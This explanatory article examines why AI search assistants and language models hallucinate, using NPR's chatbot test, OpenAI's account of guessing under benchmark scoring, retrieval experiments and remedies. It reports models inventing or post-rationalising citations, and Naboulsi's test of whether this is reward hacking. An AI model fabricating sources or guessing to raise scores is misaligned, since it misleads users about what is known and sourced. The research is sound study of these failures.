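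Google spokesperson Davis Thompson objected to NPR's method, arguing that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about normal use is fair, and it applies to NewsGuard's own audits too. But people are most likely to search for a false story when it is spreading, and questions about it are no longer rare then.

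Microsoft replied that its AI services ground their answers in search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. Grounding doesn't help when the search results are false, which was the situation NPR was testing. The questions that NPR sent to Microsoft as failures no longer produce an AI summary, and Google has updated some of its answers. Repeating the test with the same 30 questions will therefore give better results, even if the systems are no better at recognising a new false story.

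## Why search removes some errors and adds others

Tests on live assistants, such as Full Fact's daily questions, can't show whether an error came from a bad page or from the model's memory, because outsiders don't see what text reached the model. Researchers can tell the two apart by choosing the text themselves. They give a model no text, a page with the answer, a page with part of the answer, or a page that is wrong.

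### Why a model without search guesses

The best-known explanation of closed-book errors is OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues. Its argument has two parts, one about how a model first learns from text and one about how companies later train and grade it.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

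Their proof compares writing an answer with the simpler task of sorting answers into valid and wrong ones. Any language model can do the sorting if it accepts every answer whose probability is above a threshold. A model that rarely wrote wrong answers would also sort well, so where good sorting is impossible, errors in writing must follow:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times (\text{sorting error rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

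$|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is very small. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. It is usually small after the first stage of training, because that stage trains the model to match those frequencies.

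This means that for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. That share is a good estimate of how much the model hasn't seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result that didn't account for prompts or for models declining to answer.

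The 20% is approximate because the full theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the training data grows. Ignoring $\delta$, the theorem guarantees 19% with a billion training examples but only 8% with a million.

Hallucination is avoidable despite the floor. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though its probabilities would be far from those of ordinary text. Later training could push a model toward this behavior, but the second part of the argument is that common tests discourage it.

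Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, guessing is worth 0.2 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing is worth

$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6,$$

and the model should abstain. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

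OpenAI proposes writing the threshold and the penalty into the instructions of the main benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave either full credit or none, and no credit for abstaining. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score on such a test whenever the search finds no clear answer.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.80% of the subjects in the test. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer more often. Scoring by accuracy alone would rank them equally, but subtracting one point for each hallucination would give Llama about 9 out of 100 and Gemma about −20.

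The main objection to the first part is that models also make errors about things they have learned. Hu and colleagues found this with pairs of scientists, and also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices. In one, a car wash is 50 metres away and the model has to choose between walking and driving. Many models choose walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions don't depend on rare facts, so the birthday argument can't explain these errors. OpenAI's theory allows for them by including poor models as a separate cause, but it explains much less about when they occur.

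The evidence for the second part is weaker. It shows that guessing raises scores on most tests, but not that those tests caused models to guess. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions, so companies can train cautious models even though leaderboards reward guessing.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the related idea that later training rewards models for answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi used 12 versions of open models, saved before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version answered 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine, with four prompts.

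In the versions with later training, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with an invented or misused reference from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources gave a rate 28 points lower than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the rise was from 32% to 57% under the checking procedure that Naboulsi had registered in advance and later corrected.

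If training rewards invention, the increase should be steepest for real but obscure works, where a model can't recall the reference and the reward would most favor inventing one. The rate for those works rose from 4.8% before later training to 56.7% at the end of it, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works, so this more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. The experiment included no frontier models.

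### A page that contains the answer

Search helps most with the facts that the birthday argument covers, because a search engine needs to find only one page that states a fact, while the fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model learns it.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, the same questions with and without retrieved text. The questions came from Musique and HotPotQA, two collections in which many questions require combining facts from several passages. The results are percentages of all questions.

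| Questions | Text | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | None | 6.6 | 29.8 | 63.6 |
| Musique | Retrieved | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 |
| HotPotQA | None | 32.0 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
| HotPotQA | Retrieved | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |

On HotPotQA, retrieval cut wrong answers by 16 percentage points. On Musique, right answers rose by 22 points but wrong ones fell by only 4, because the model also declined to answer far fewer questions. Someone who looked only at accuracy would overestimate how much search reduced wrong answers.

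Mistral 7B was a weak model even by 2024 standards. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, browsing removed most of the wrong claims from biographies written by much stronger models.

### A page that contains part of the answer

Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. If the question is where Bob was born, a page is sufficient if it states that his mother was born in New York and that all her children were born there too. His mother's birthplace alone would not be enough. The page doesn't have to be correct, because the definition is meant for cases where nobody knows the right answer yet.

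They labelled 115 questions and texts by hand. The texts were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for the other 52. The insufficient texts were deliberately misleading and often named the person or thing in the question. The table gives percentages within each group.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
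| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Even with sufficient text, four of the five models got more than a tenth of the questions wrong, so better retrieval alone wouldn't eliminate errors. With insufficient text, all five declined at least half of the questions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered more than a third wrong. GPT-4o's error rate was about the same in both cases. The groups are small, and Claude's 3.2% is only two answers.

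It's harder to show that an incomplete page is worse than no page. Joren and colleagues report that retrieval made models decline to answer fewer questions: the share fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. They suggest that being given any text may make a model more confident.

That may be right, but good retrieval should also reduce abstention. Gemini's 100% matches its closed-book result on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. A model should decline those questions without search and answer them when given the right page. A better measure of the harm would be how many questions a model declines without text but gets wrong after reading an incomplete page.

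OpenAI's tests with broken browsing tools suggest that newer models are better at reporting that a search failed. But a missing page is easier to detect than a single fact missing from a relevant page, so these tests are only indirect evidence of how models handle incomplete text.

### A page that contradicts what the model learned

*ClashEval* (2024) compares the answer a model gives from memory with the answer on a page placed in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose the wrong answer, separately for cases where only the memory was right and cases where only the page was. All the models are versions available in 2024.

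| Model | Followed a false page | Ignored a true page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

(In the remaining cases, the model gave the right answer or one that matched neither side.)

All five models replaced a correct answer from memory with false information from a page far more often than they ignored an accurate page. Instructing them to rely only on the page would therefore make them ignore fewer accurate pages but repeat more false information, which was already the more common error.

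The value of such an instruction depends on the quality of the search results. When a page conflicted with its memory, Claude Opus answered correctly in 90.1% of cases where the page was right and 58.5% of cases where its memory was right. Always copying the page would give the correct answer in 100% of the first group and 0% of the second. The two strategies are equally accurate when the page is right in about 86% of conflicts, and above that, always copying is more accurate. Copying may therefore be the better policy for drug doses from an official database, but it would do very badly on a rumour that circulates mainly on planted websites.

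These rates shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The closest to an update is NPR's 2026 test, in which chatbots debunked most of the false stories. But a chatbot that searches may find several conflicting pages, so NPR's result doesn't show how often a model rejects a single false page based on what it learned in training.

### Citations attached to what the model already knew

Models often answer correctly even when the text they are given is insufficient. On three larger collections of questions, Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered between 33% and 61% of the questions with insufficient text. One such question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model had to supply the role from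 memory.

Some of the correct answers have other explanations. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and the model that labelled the texts in these larger collections made mistakes. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. But filling gaps from memory is clearly common, and in this experiment it often improved accuracy.

Answering from memory becomes a problem when the system adds citations. If a search assistant answered the sitcom question correctly but linked to the page about the film, the answer would be true but unfaithful to its source, like the claim about the lighthouse's electric lamp. If the model's memory were wrong, the link would make the error look well sourced.

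Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found a related problem that citation audits can't detect. A model can write a statement from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree with it, which they call post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked what they call faithfulness, meaning that the model hadn't relied on the cited page, even if the page supported the statement.

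The 57% is the highest figure they found, so it isn't a typical rate. A post-rationalised link does the reader no harm if the page supports the statement. But when no page does, the model can cite one that is merely on the same subject. This could explain some of the unsupported citations that *DeepTRACE* found in search assistants in August 2025, although misreading a page would produce the same result. Naboulsi's experiment gives newer evidence of the underlying tendency. When asked for citations, models produced references whether or not they had learned any real ones.

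### Measured gains and costs of the remedies

The most obvious remedy for incomplete text is to decline whenever the text is insufficient, but this would throw away all the correct answers that models complete from memory. Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals. A separate model judges whether the text is sufficient, and the answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is right. A logistic regression turns these into a probability of error:

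$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a + b s + c q)}}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, $q$ is the model's own estimate, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted to past answers. The system declines to answer when the probability of error exceeds a limit, which the operator can set for each use.

This raised the share of right answers among those given by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using the model's own estimate alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on HotPotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. At that setting, about 30% of questions get no answer, and a second model has to read all the retrieved text. Gemma 27B gained nothing on Musique, where it got only 18.4% of the questions right to begin with.

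A simpler method is to tell the model to abstain when evidence is missing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o never answered a question they should have declined. GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 6% of questions, and adding a separate check lowered this to 4%, a difference of one question.

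However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. That figure is uncertain because both were right on at least 96% of the 50 questions, so each model needlessly refused two at most. The result is still encouraging, but short questions with clearly missing evidence are much easier than a long report in which one sentence out of a hundred lacks support.

Training a model to abstain has worked less reliably. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions. For 400 of these, the text provided was insufficient, so they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On Musique, the trained model declined only 2.2% of the questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Most of the training examples still had an answer, so the model may have learned mainly to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer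 In Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success from using reinforcement learning to reward the model for each "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

An assistant that declines too many questions is useless. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. The paper recommends that models also tell users where to find reliable information when they decline. OpenAI points out that it can be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in that language, but a model that has learned some must assess each question separately.

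Another remedy is to check every claim against its source before the user sees the answer, but the gain depends on the checker's accuracy. When ChatGPT judged biographies written by Perplexity AI in 2023, about a third of the claims it flagged were supported, and it missed about a third of the unsupported ones. If an assistant had deleted every claim ChatGPT flagged, then out of 100 claims, of which about 72 were supported, it would have deleted about 19 unsupported claims and 9 supported ones. Factual precision would have risen from about 72% to 87%, but the biographies would have lost one in eight of their supported claims.

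This estimate comes from an old judge, and a newer judge would probably do better. Checks with a clear answer, such as Rao and colleagues' test for dead links, already work much better.

Quoting the source avoids paraphrasing errors, but the evidence for this is only indirect. In the 2023 audit, Bing Chat copied closely from its sources, and its citations were accurate but its answers were less helpful. The EBU found that models can also misquote, so it is safer to have ordinary software copy the passage from the page.
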